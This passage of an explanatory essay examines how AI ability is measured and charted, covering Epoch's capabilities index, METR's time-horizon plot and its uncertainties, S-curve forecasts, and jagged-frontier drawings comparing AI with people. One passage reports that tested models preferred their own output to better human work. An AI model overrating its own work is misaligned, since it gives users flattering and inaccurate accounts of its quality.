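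In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

### A scale for models may not fit people

A factor that ranks AI models against each other need not rank AI against people. Another invented example shows why:

| | Written exam | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 25 |
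| Model C | 80 | 40 |
| Person | 40 | 95 |

Each model's exam score is exactly twice its puzzle score, so the first principal component captures 100% of the variation between the models, and a single scale fits them perfectly. But the exam puts the person between models A and B, while the puzzles put the person far above model C. The perfect fit among the models doesn't help us choose between these positions.

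Real scores can look like this. The models that fell so far behind people on Zhang and colleagues' visual puzzles do very well on academic exams. Lewis expects that both general factors would weaken if models took IQ tests and people took AI benchmarks. He thinks each factor works because human brains are built alike, and so are language models. He imagines that a scientist who was a bat would find human abilities uneven too, with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

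The method can also hide weaknesses that all the models share. If every AI scored 1 out of 10 on long-term memory, those scores would not vary between models and so would add nothing to the first component, however much an employer cared about memory. Epoch's index has a similar problem, since a benchmark on which all models score near zero does little to tell them apart. Both methods weight a test by how well it separates the models, regardless of what the task is worth.

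### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI has compared its index with models' performance on its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch expects of human work. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the available marks.

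Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

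Hong and colleagues suggest why a model's benchmark scores can differ from its performance at work. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test, as schools do with pupils.

The tasks behind the 17-point gap all come from one research organisation, so the gap does not show that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports another composite, based on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, though it did badly at software engineering. In November 2026 the two models were thus level on one composite, Fable 5.2 led on a second, and GPT-6.2 Astra led on a third.

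### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that no choice of weights could settle such cases. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people in some abilities and fall below them in others. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard, because a savant system can become superhuman without ever having a humanlike mix of abilities.

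Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject the single scale itself. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Turning this into one number would require dividing all possible goals and environments into types, weighting each type, scoring the system on each, and choosing a formula to combine the scores. They argue that every step involves arbitrary choices. If one scoring scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

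Using human abilities as the standard does not solve the problem, in their view, because it favours whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn language easily but have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly. They cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Calling a chess program stupid because it cannot drive a car is the same mistake a dolphin would make if it judged people by their performance in the sea.

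They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in unfamiliar patterns. One of their examples is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This weakens the claim, made by critics, that such errors prove the program understands nothing. Optical illusions lead people into ridiculous mistakes too, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

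Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one silly error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that one high score, for instance on an IQ test, does not show that it has broad humanlike abilities. The same caution applies to GPT-4's bar exam result, discussed earlier. A silly error can still matter a great deal for a particular use. A model that miscounts objects is a poor choice for checking stock, however intelligent it is otherwise.

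Their argument is strongest for comparisons between AI and people, where strengths and weaknesses differ most. They say that reducing abilities to one scale loses a huge amount of information only to the extent that the abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate strongly among AI models, so the argument is weaker for comparisons between them. When a new model beats an old one on every task, Model X and Model Y will rank the two in the same order.

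### Useful indices without a unique answer

Defenders of an index usually argue that it can be useful without being the only correct one. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that matches no household's purchases exactly, and a different basket would give a different figure. Central banks use the number anyway, because it tracks something they care about and everyone can see what went into it.

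By this standard, an index is better the more it helps someone predict or decide. Zhu tested this on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using tools. Zhu hid each one in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement, though it disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore held most of the useful information, but Zhu was only predicting benchmarks from other benchmarks. Epoch's office tasks are a harder test, and the index missed a 17-point gap there.

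An index's developers can also be open about its purpose. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of GDPx because they wanted to track the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. Readers who work in the excluded fields can therefore see why they should probably ignore the result. Soon after the ECI launched, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* announced a plan to let users choose their own set of benchmarks, so they could check whether a model's lead depends on the selection. Adding a human line to the chart would require people's scores on the same benchmarks, and evidence that one number can describe the differences between people and models as well as it describes those among models.

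## Curves over time against a human reference

Some of the most widely shared charts of AI progress include a line for human performance. Their makers give each benchmark its own curve, which avoids the need for one overall index. They rescale the scores so that human performance is at the same height on every test. The curves rise over the years and cross the human line one after another.

### Benchmark curves with a human line

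Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew an influential version in 2021 for their paper on Dynabench, a platform for testing language models. It covers six benchmarks, including ImageNet, the handwriting test MNIST and the reading test SQuAD. They rescaled each result as

rescaled score = (AI score − human score) / (human score − first AI score)

so the first AI result on every test becomes −1 and the human score becomes 0. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global trends, added newer benchmarks and multiplied the scale by 100, so its curves start at −100. It labels them with abilities such as "reading comprehension" instead of the names of tests, which makes it easy to forget that each curve stands for a single benchmark. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, used a simpler rule in its 2025 edition. It divides the best AI score by the human score, which puts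 humans at 100%.

These rules give the tests a common human line but not a common unit, as two invented tests show:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First AI score | 20 | 88 |
| Human score | 90 | 90 |
| Latest AI score | 92 | 92 |
| Position on the Our World in Data scale | +3 | +100 |
| Position on the AI Index scale | 102% | 102% |

The AI scores two points higher than people on both tests. On the Our World in Data scale, though, it appears barely above the human line on Test A and far above it on Test B, only because the first AI to take Test B already scored well.

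The human reference line stands for different people on different tests. On SQuAD, it shows how well one crowd worker's answers match those of other crowd workers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it is an estimate of expert accuracy based partly on the results of top candidates in real exams. For MATH, a handful of people each attempted 20 problems. A doctoral student who was not fond of mathematics solved eight, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

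The AI Index uses the medallist's 90% as its human baseline. The best model of mid-2022 scored 50%, which is 56% of the medallist's score but 125% of the student's. The choice between them moves the date when models pass the human baseline by roughly two years.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. If AI has overtaken people on 12 tests out of 100 and an illustrator plots only those 12, every curve on the chart crosses the human line. The illustrator may not intend to mislead, because long series of scores exist mainly for benchmarks that many teams have worked on, and teams prefer benchmarks where progress looks possible. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, acknowledges in a January 2026 note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. AI will probably overtake people quickly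 on tests chosen that way.

Tests on which people are far ahead of AI rarely appear on these charts. On the visual puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the best model without tools would be at 11% on the AI Index scale.

Kiela and colleagues drew their chart to criticise benchmarks. Models had taken well over a decade to match people on MNIST but only about a year on GLUE, a set of language tests, and they still failed on simple examples outside the tests. Shown without that argument, the curves look like a record of machines overtaking people at one ability after another.

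### How METR measures a time horizon

Curves like these also must flatten near the top, because scores can't exceed 100%. METR therefore measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR's plot has no separate line for human performance, because the vertical axis already shows how long the tasks take people.

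METR starts by timing people on its tasks. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people it hires have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

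Each AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes people, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is 50%. Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 67% at one-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

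Finally, METR plots each model's horizon, on a logarithmic axis, against its release date and draws a straight line through the record-setting models. The horizon is about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method itself doesn't make the points fall along a line.

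### Linear and logarithmic axes

The scale of the axis changes how this growth looks. In an invented series of models, the horizon doubles five times, from one hour to 32. The table shows how much of the chart's height each doubling fills on a linear axis from 0 to 32 hours and on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 32 hours.

| Doubling | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 3% | 20% |
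| 2 to 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 20% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 25% | 20% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 50% | 20% |

The rate of growth is the same throughout, but on the linear axis the early models lie almost flat along the bottom and the curve then rises steeply, as if something had changed recently. The steep rise always appears at the newest models, because the latest doubling fills half the height of the chart, as it would have in a chart drawn when the record was four hours.

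On the logarithmic axis, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the line bends if the doubling speeds up or slows down, so this axis is better for judging whether the trend is changing. But a rise from 16 hours to 32 looks no bigger than a rise from one minute to two, and an employer would care far more about the first.

A logarithmic axis also makes each doubling look like an equal step in ability. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does over most of the range, but that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on the plot. In the terms used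 earlier, the axis is an interval scale for human time but only roughly an interval scale for AI ability.

### Error ranges and the limits of the task set

The dots are much less certain than they look. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR's estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper arm of that error bar is about twice as long as the lower one on a logarithmic axis and about eight times as long on a linear axis.

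The intervals are wide because the suite contains few long tasks, and none that takes more than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March 2026 study of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, even though its performance would have been better. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

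Excluding the tasks METR has made public lowers the same model's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, largely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

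When METR released the 228-task suite in January, it noted that relatively few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning to the plot that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A dot at 20 hours therefore shows little more than that a model does well on almost every task in the suite.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The same report put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The longest tasks are a weak point because METR estimated how long they would take people.

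The trend is much more certain than the individual points on the graph. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

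If every task really took people twice as long as METR estimates, every dot on the logarithmic axis would move up by one doubling and the slope of the line would stay the same. The slope would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. They could, because METR has no human timings for most of the longer tasks. If it has overestimated how long those tasks take people, the recent acceleration is smaller than it appears.

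### What readers get wrong about the plot

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article about METR's plot headlined "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". The January note had already listed many of the misreadings.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It is most often misread as the length of time an AI can work on its own, but an AI that succeeds at such a task usually finishes several times faster than a person. A long string of short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

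A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average over tasks that an AI may find easier or harder. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks GPT-5 always completes can delegate them with some confidence, but the horizon alone does not identify them.

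A 50% success rate is far too low for work where mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The January note suggests that automating such work may require a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon with its present methods. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

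Many readers also apply the figure to work that METR did not test. When METR repeated the exercise in other fields, the horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but the horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and automatic marking, and the people timed on them have no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of a new contractor's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, which METR considered more like real work. It argues that this should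 have been the headline result.

Later results support that concern. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes a task in the November update in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real work set by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

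In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people, not METR, projected the longer horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index, so the comparison is better evidence against using the plot to predict performance at work than against METR's measurements.

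In the February article, the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji raised a more basic doubt about whether longer tasks are necessarily harder. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. But METR found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks, and OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success. A time horizon would be a poor measure of AI ability on tasks like these.

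### Exponential growth or an S-curve

The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so the same data points can support very different forecasts. An S-curve steepens until its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. In the February 2026 preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

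They also proposed an explanation for why progress had looked exponential. In their second model, the horizon is

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where "base" is the ability a model gets from its general training, "reasoning" is what it gains from training in step-by-step thinking, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Each ability follows its own S-curve. The base curve had its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected one for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that when several S-curves follow one another and multiply together, the total can keep climbing steeply until the last of them levels off. On this view, exponential progress depends on a supply of new breakthroughs.

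Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of axis. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues fitted their first S-curve to the horizons themselves, so errors on the newest models, which have by far the longest horizons, count the most. By that measure, their curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the comparison is unfair, because the two curves minimise different errors and theirs has more parameters.

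Later models give a better test. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to that value, its ceiling could hardly have been much above four and a half hours. About two weeks after the preprint appeared, METR added Opus 4.6 to its plot. METR's estimate for that model was about 12 hours, even after a correction in early March lowered the horizons of recent models. The bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was still above the ceiling.

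The two-part model held up longer because its projections stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and only then levelled off. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, the record would have been about seven hours on that date. By November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, a working week, on METR's new suite, and the doubling time had shortened. The change of suite makes the comparison rough, but such a large difference is hard to reconcile with a plateau. The slowdown did not come when predicted, though Ge and colleagues had presented it as a plausible alternative and not a firm forecast. A later plateau remains possible.

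METR defends the exponential by saying that it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line on a linear axis or a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a fixed date. It rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that without data from the flattening part of the curve, small changes in the dots can move the estimated ceiling enormously. For example, the February fit implied a ceiling that a single new model passed within weeks.

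This defence covers the past better than the future. The January note itself warns against speculating about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, and nobody has settled how much help an AI should get in such a test. According to the note, there is also a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising with task length at the same rate. Over some future stretch of the axis, it could rise as little as it does between two and 30 minutes, and the horizon would then jump while ability barely changed. It could also rise so steeply that real gains in ability would hardly raise the horizon.

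## Drawings of uneven ability in two dimensions

A ladder, an index or a benchmark curve shows an AI system's ability as a single height at any given time. Some illustrators instead spread abilities across two dimensions, so that a system can be ahead of people in one direction and behind them in another. Such a drawing can show an AI like the one in the six invented scores, which is superhuman at arithmetic and far below people at long-term memory. Readers can also misread it in more ways, because a flat shape has angles, distances and an area, and the illustrator may have given a meaning to only one of them.

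### Moravec's landscape and the rising water

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), describes an early picture of this kind in words alone. It presents a "landscape of human competence" in which arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Computers are like water slowly flooding this land. The flood began around 1950, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Deep Blue had just beaten Kasparov at chess, and in 1996 a program called EQP had proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within another half-century if it kept rising at the same rate.

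The physicist Max Tegmark drew the landscape for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to his caption, which Alan D. Thompson (2023) reproduces in *AI: The Great Flood*, the height of the land represents difficulty for computers, and the sea level represents what computers can do.

The map would look very different if height showed how difficult tasks are for people. Walking is on a peak although toddlers learn it, and multiplying long numbers is in a valley although people find it hard. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, observes that the difficulty of a task for humans is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but until the 2010s they could not match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. Moravec's explanation is that people, unlike computers, evolved to be strong at skills that have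 long mattered for survival, and are weak at the rest.

Under Tegmark's definition, we can tell roughly how high a task was once the water has covered it, but we can only guess the height of a task that is still dry. Moravec bases his guesses on how long each skill has been evolving, and expects the oldest skills to be the hardest for machines. This gives only a rough order, so we can't tell from it whether social interaction is higher than hand-eye coordination, or by how much.

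Neither the horizontal directions nor area has a stated meaning. Tegmark could have made the peak for social interaction broad or narrow without contradicting his caption. Readers can't conclude from the remaining dry land that AI has yet to match a third of human abilities, because the amount of dry land depends on how wide the illustrator drew the hills.

The water also has a single level, so the AI's ability is still one number, as it is on a ladder, and all the unevenness is in the land. The landscape therefore cannot show two AI systems with opposite strengths, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on mathematics and software engineering, because the one with the higher water level would be at least as good as the other at everything.

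The water also doesn't have to rise steadily. According to Moravec, the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, then doubled every year, reaching 500 million by 1998. Tegmark expects something like Bostrom's crossover when the water reaches AI design, after which machines can improve machines and the remaining land could disappear quickly. The height of AI design therefore matters more than the height of any other task. If it is lower than walking or social interaction, the water would start rising faster before it reached those tasks.

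Both men also used the landscape to explain why people stop being impressed by what computers can do. Moravec recalls that the first computers to do the arithmetic of thousands of mathematicians were called "giant brains", though few people would now call a calculator intelligent. In a passage of *Life 3.0* quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Tegmark complains of critics who count only the tasks computers can't yet do as real intelligence, as earlier critics did with Go before computers mastered it.

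### An outline with no weak side

In the flood picture, AI reaches human level at everything only when the water covers the last peak. By then the lowlands are deep underwater, so AI is already far above human level at the tasks it matched first. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) illustrates the same point about the first "human-level" machine with a figure from the reading group on Bostrom's book.

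If the AI's weak scores in the invented six-task example were raised to 5, its outline would touch the human's at three tasks and extend well beyond it at the other three. The outlines of two such different sets of abilities would match only by coincidence, though someone who hears "human-level" may imagine that they do match.

These drawings show skill as distance from the centre, but they don't show cost. AI Impacts distinguishes an AI that can reproduce human work at any price, even ten billion dollars a year, from one that is as cheap as a person. The two could have identical outlines, although only the cheap one would take many people's jobs. AI Impacts also imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts for much less money, and those machines would still be inside the human outline.

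### The jagged frontier

Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, popularised a different drawing in his 2023 blog post *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. An irregular line, the frontier, separates the tasks that AI can do from those it cannot, and a smooth dashed line joins tasks that people find about equally hard. The frontier weaves across the dashed line, so AI may do one task easily and fail at another that looks equally hard. Toner used an adapted version to explain what "jagged" means in the talk in which she criticised Aschenbrenner's chart.

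Moving along the dashed line changes the kind of task, and the kinds are in no particular order. People consider tasks harder the further out they are, and easier the further in. Area has no meaning here either.

The tasks on the dashed line in Mollick's picture only have to look equally hard, and they could all be routine office tasks. If AI fails at one of them, that shows a surprising weakness, but the drawing does not show how well people do it. The line is still easy to mistake for the limit of human ability. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes the picture as a jagged AI frontier set against a circular frontier of human capability, with the two sides "tied" where the lines meet.

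### The experiment with consultants

The term comes from an experiment that Mollick ran with eight co-authors and the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. They released a working paper that September and published the journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), three years later. The results describe people working with GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, which newer models have long since surpassed.

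The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Doing well could affect the consultants' bonuses.

The main exercise for 385 of them was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had produced good answers from simple prompts, so this work was inside the frontier. The other 373 had to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial human guidance.

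| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: how coherent the advice was, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe launch, consultants with GPT-4 also worked about a quarter faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the half who did worse on the baseline task improved by 31%, and the half who did better by 11%. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. The introduction to prompting may have lowered accuracy further, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

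The last row of the table may worry a manager most, because consultants with GPT-4 wrote more coherent and persuasive advice even when their recommendation was wrong. Graders who did not know the right answer gave them higher marks, and a client who did not know it might well be persuaded too. The row also shows that one assignment can fall on both sides of the frontier. GPT-4 helped with the writing but hurt the analysis, so a consultant would have needed to use it only for the writing.

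The experiment is good evidence that people can do worse when they use AI on work that looks suitable for it. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the frontier, because the researchers decided in advance which side each exercise should be on, revised the exercises to fit, and placed only one outside. Even on that exercise, where success was less likely with GPT-4, about 65% of the consultants using it gave the right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe their drawing, which ChatGPT produced from their prompts, as stylised and not based on specific tasks or effect sizes.

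### Pueyo's blob and Fraser's stars

In November 2025 the writer Tomas Pueyo posted a series of drawings on X in which a pink blob, representing AI, is laid over a clean blue circle, representing people. The circle stays the same size throughout. In the stage labelled "AI is a fun toy", the blob is a small irregular patch inside the circle. It then grows through a stage where AI helps with some tasks, and pushes spikes out beyond the circle. By the last stage, "AGI", it has covered the circle and spread far past it.

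*The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post by Mollick on One Useful Thing, sets out the reasoning: human ability is more or less fixed, while AI's is growing fast. On this view, an AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that will hardly matter once it runs vending machines better than any person.

Romero objects to the final label because AGI in the usual sense would be a pink circle that exactly matches the blue one. An uneven blob never takes that shape as it grows, for the same reason AI Impacts gave about the first "human-level" machine.

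Colin Fraser, a data scientist, replied with two drawings. In one, the human is still a circle but the AI is a star. As the AI improves, its spikes grow longer, but the gaps between them stay almost as deep as before and parts of the circle remain uncovered. In the other, the human is also a star, with spikes that point in different directions from the AI's. Romero prefers Pueyo's lopsided blob to Fraser's regular star in one respect, because AI does not improve equally at everything it is good at. But he thinks Fraser is right about the gaps.

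The two-star drawing soon reached a larger audience when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) reproduced a version in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, with the human in blue and the AI in red. He apologised for having lost track of the original post, which Romero identifies as Fraser's. Karpathy liked the drawing because it shows that human intelligence is jagged too, "in its own different way".

Karpathy also attributes the AI's spikes to how it is trained. Evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe, while developers train language models to imitate text, to earn rewards on puzzles and to please the people who rate their answers. In 2025 developers put much more effort into training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and models improved most on tasks close to those problems. Benchmarks usually have checkable answers too, so developers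 can train models on similar material until the scores rise. An outline based on benchmark scores might therefore look rounder than one showing the AI's actual abilities, because its greatest weaknesses could be on tasks the benchmarks don't cover.

### What the share of the circle means

In Pueyo's sequence and in Fraser's drawing of a star on a circle, angle stands for the kind of task and distance from the centre for ability relative to people. The angles have no labels, so readers can't tell which task a spike represents. Distance has no unit, so a spike twice as long as another suggests a bigger advantage over people, but not how much bigger.

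Area is the most tempting part to read, because Pueyo's story is about how much of the circle AI has covered. Romero puts the share at more than 90 to 95% by the time people might speak of AGI. The six invented scores show what such a figure depends on. Give each task an equal slice of the circle and fill the slice outwards from the centre, as far as the AI's score relative to the human's. The AI fills the arithmetic, coding and factual recall slices completely. It reaches 80% of the way to the edge for running a shop, 60% for visual puzzles and 20% for long-term memory. Area grows with the square of distance, so it covers 64%, 36% and 4% of those slices. Over the whole circle, it covers

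(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 6 = 67%.

Someone who averaged the distances would get 77%. An illustrator who counted arithmetic, coding and factual recall as one ability, "computer work", would have four slices instead of six, and the covered area would fall to 51%. The AI's scores are the same in all three calculations. The percentage depends on how the illustrator divides human ability into slices, and there is no agreed way to divide it.

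Even an agreed percentage would be a poor guide to how many jobs AI could take over, because a job usually combines tasks from all round the circle. Mollick gives the example of researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of the medical evidence on a question. The work would normally have taken about twelve person-years, and the AI system did it in two days, more accurately than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data. The process still needed a person to fill these gaps, even though they caused less than 1% of the errors and would be a barely visible sliver of blue on a drawing.

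Some delays can't be shown on the drawing. If an AI proposes ten times as many good drugs, they still have to go through clinical trials, which need patients and time.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised a more general objection to Pueyo's picture, that cognitive tasks vary along far too many dimensions for a flat shape to represent them well.

### Why the human is a circle

The human is a circle in these drawings because the illustrator uses human ability as the unit of distance in every direction. This is like dividing each score by the human's score on the same task. The human then gets 1 on everything, and joining points that are all one unit from the centre gives a circle. A chess program or a six-year-old would also be a circle if their scores were used as the unit, so the shape comes from the choice of unit and not from a measurement of human ability.

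On the six invented scores, it is just as easy to divide by the AI's score instead:

| Task | AI's score when the human is 1 | Human's score when the AI is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Coding | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Factual recall | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Running a shop | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Visual puzzles | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Long-term memory | 0.2 | 5.0 |

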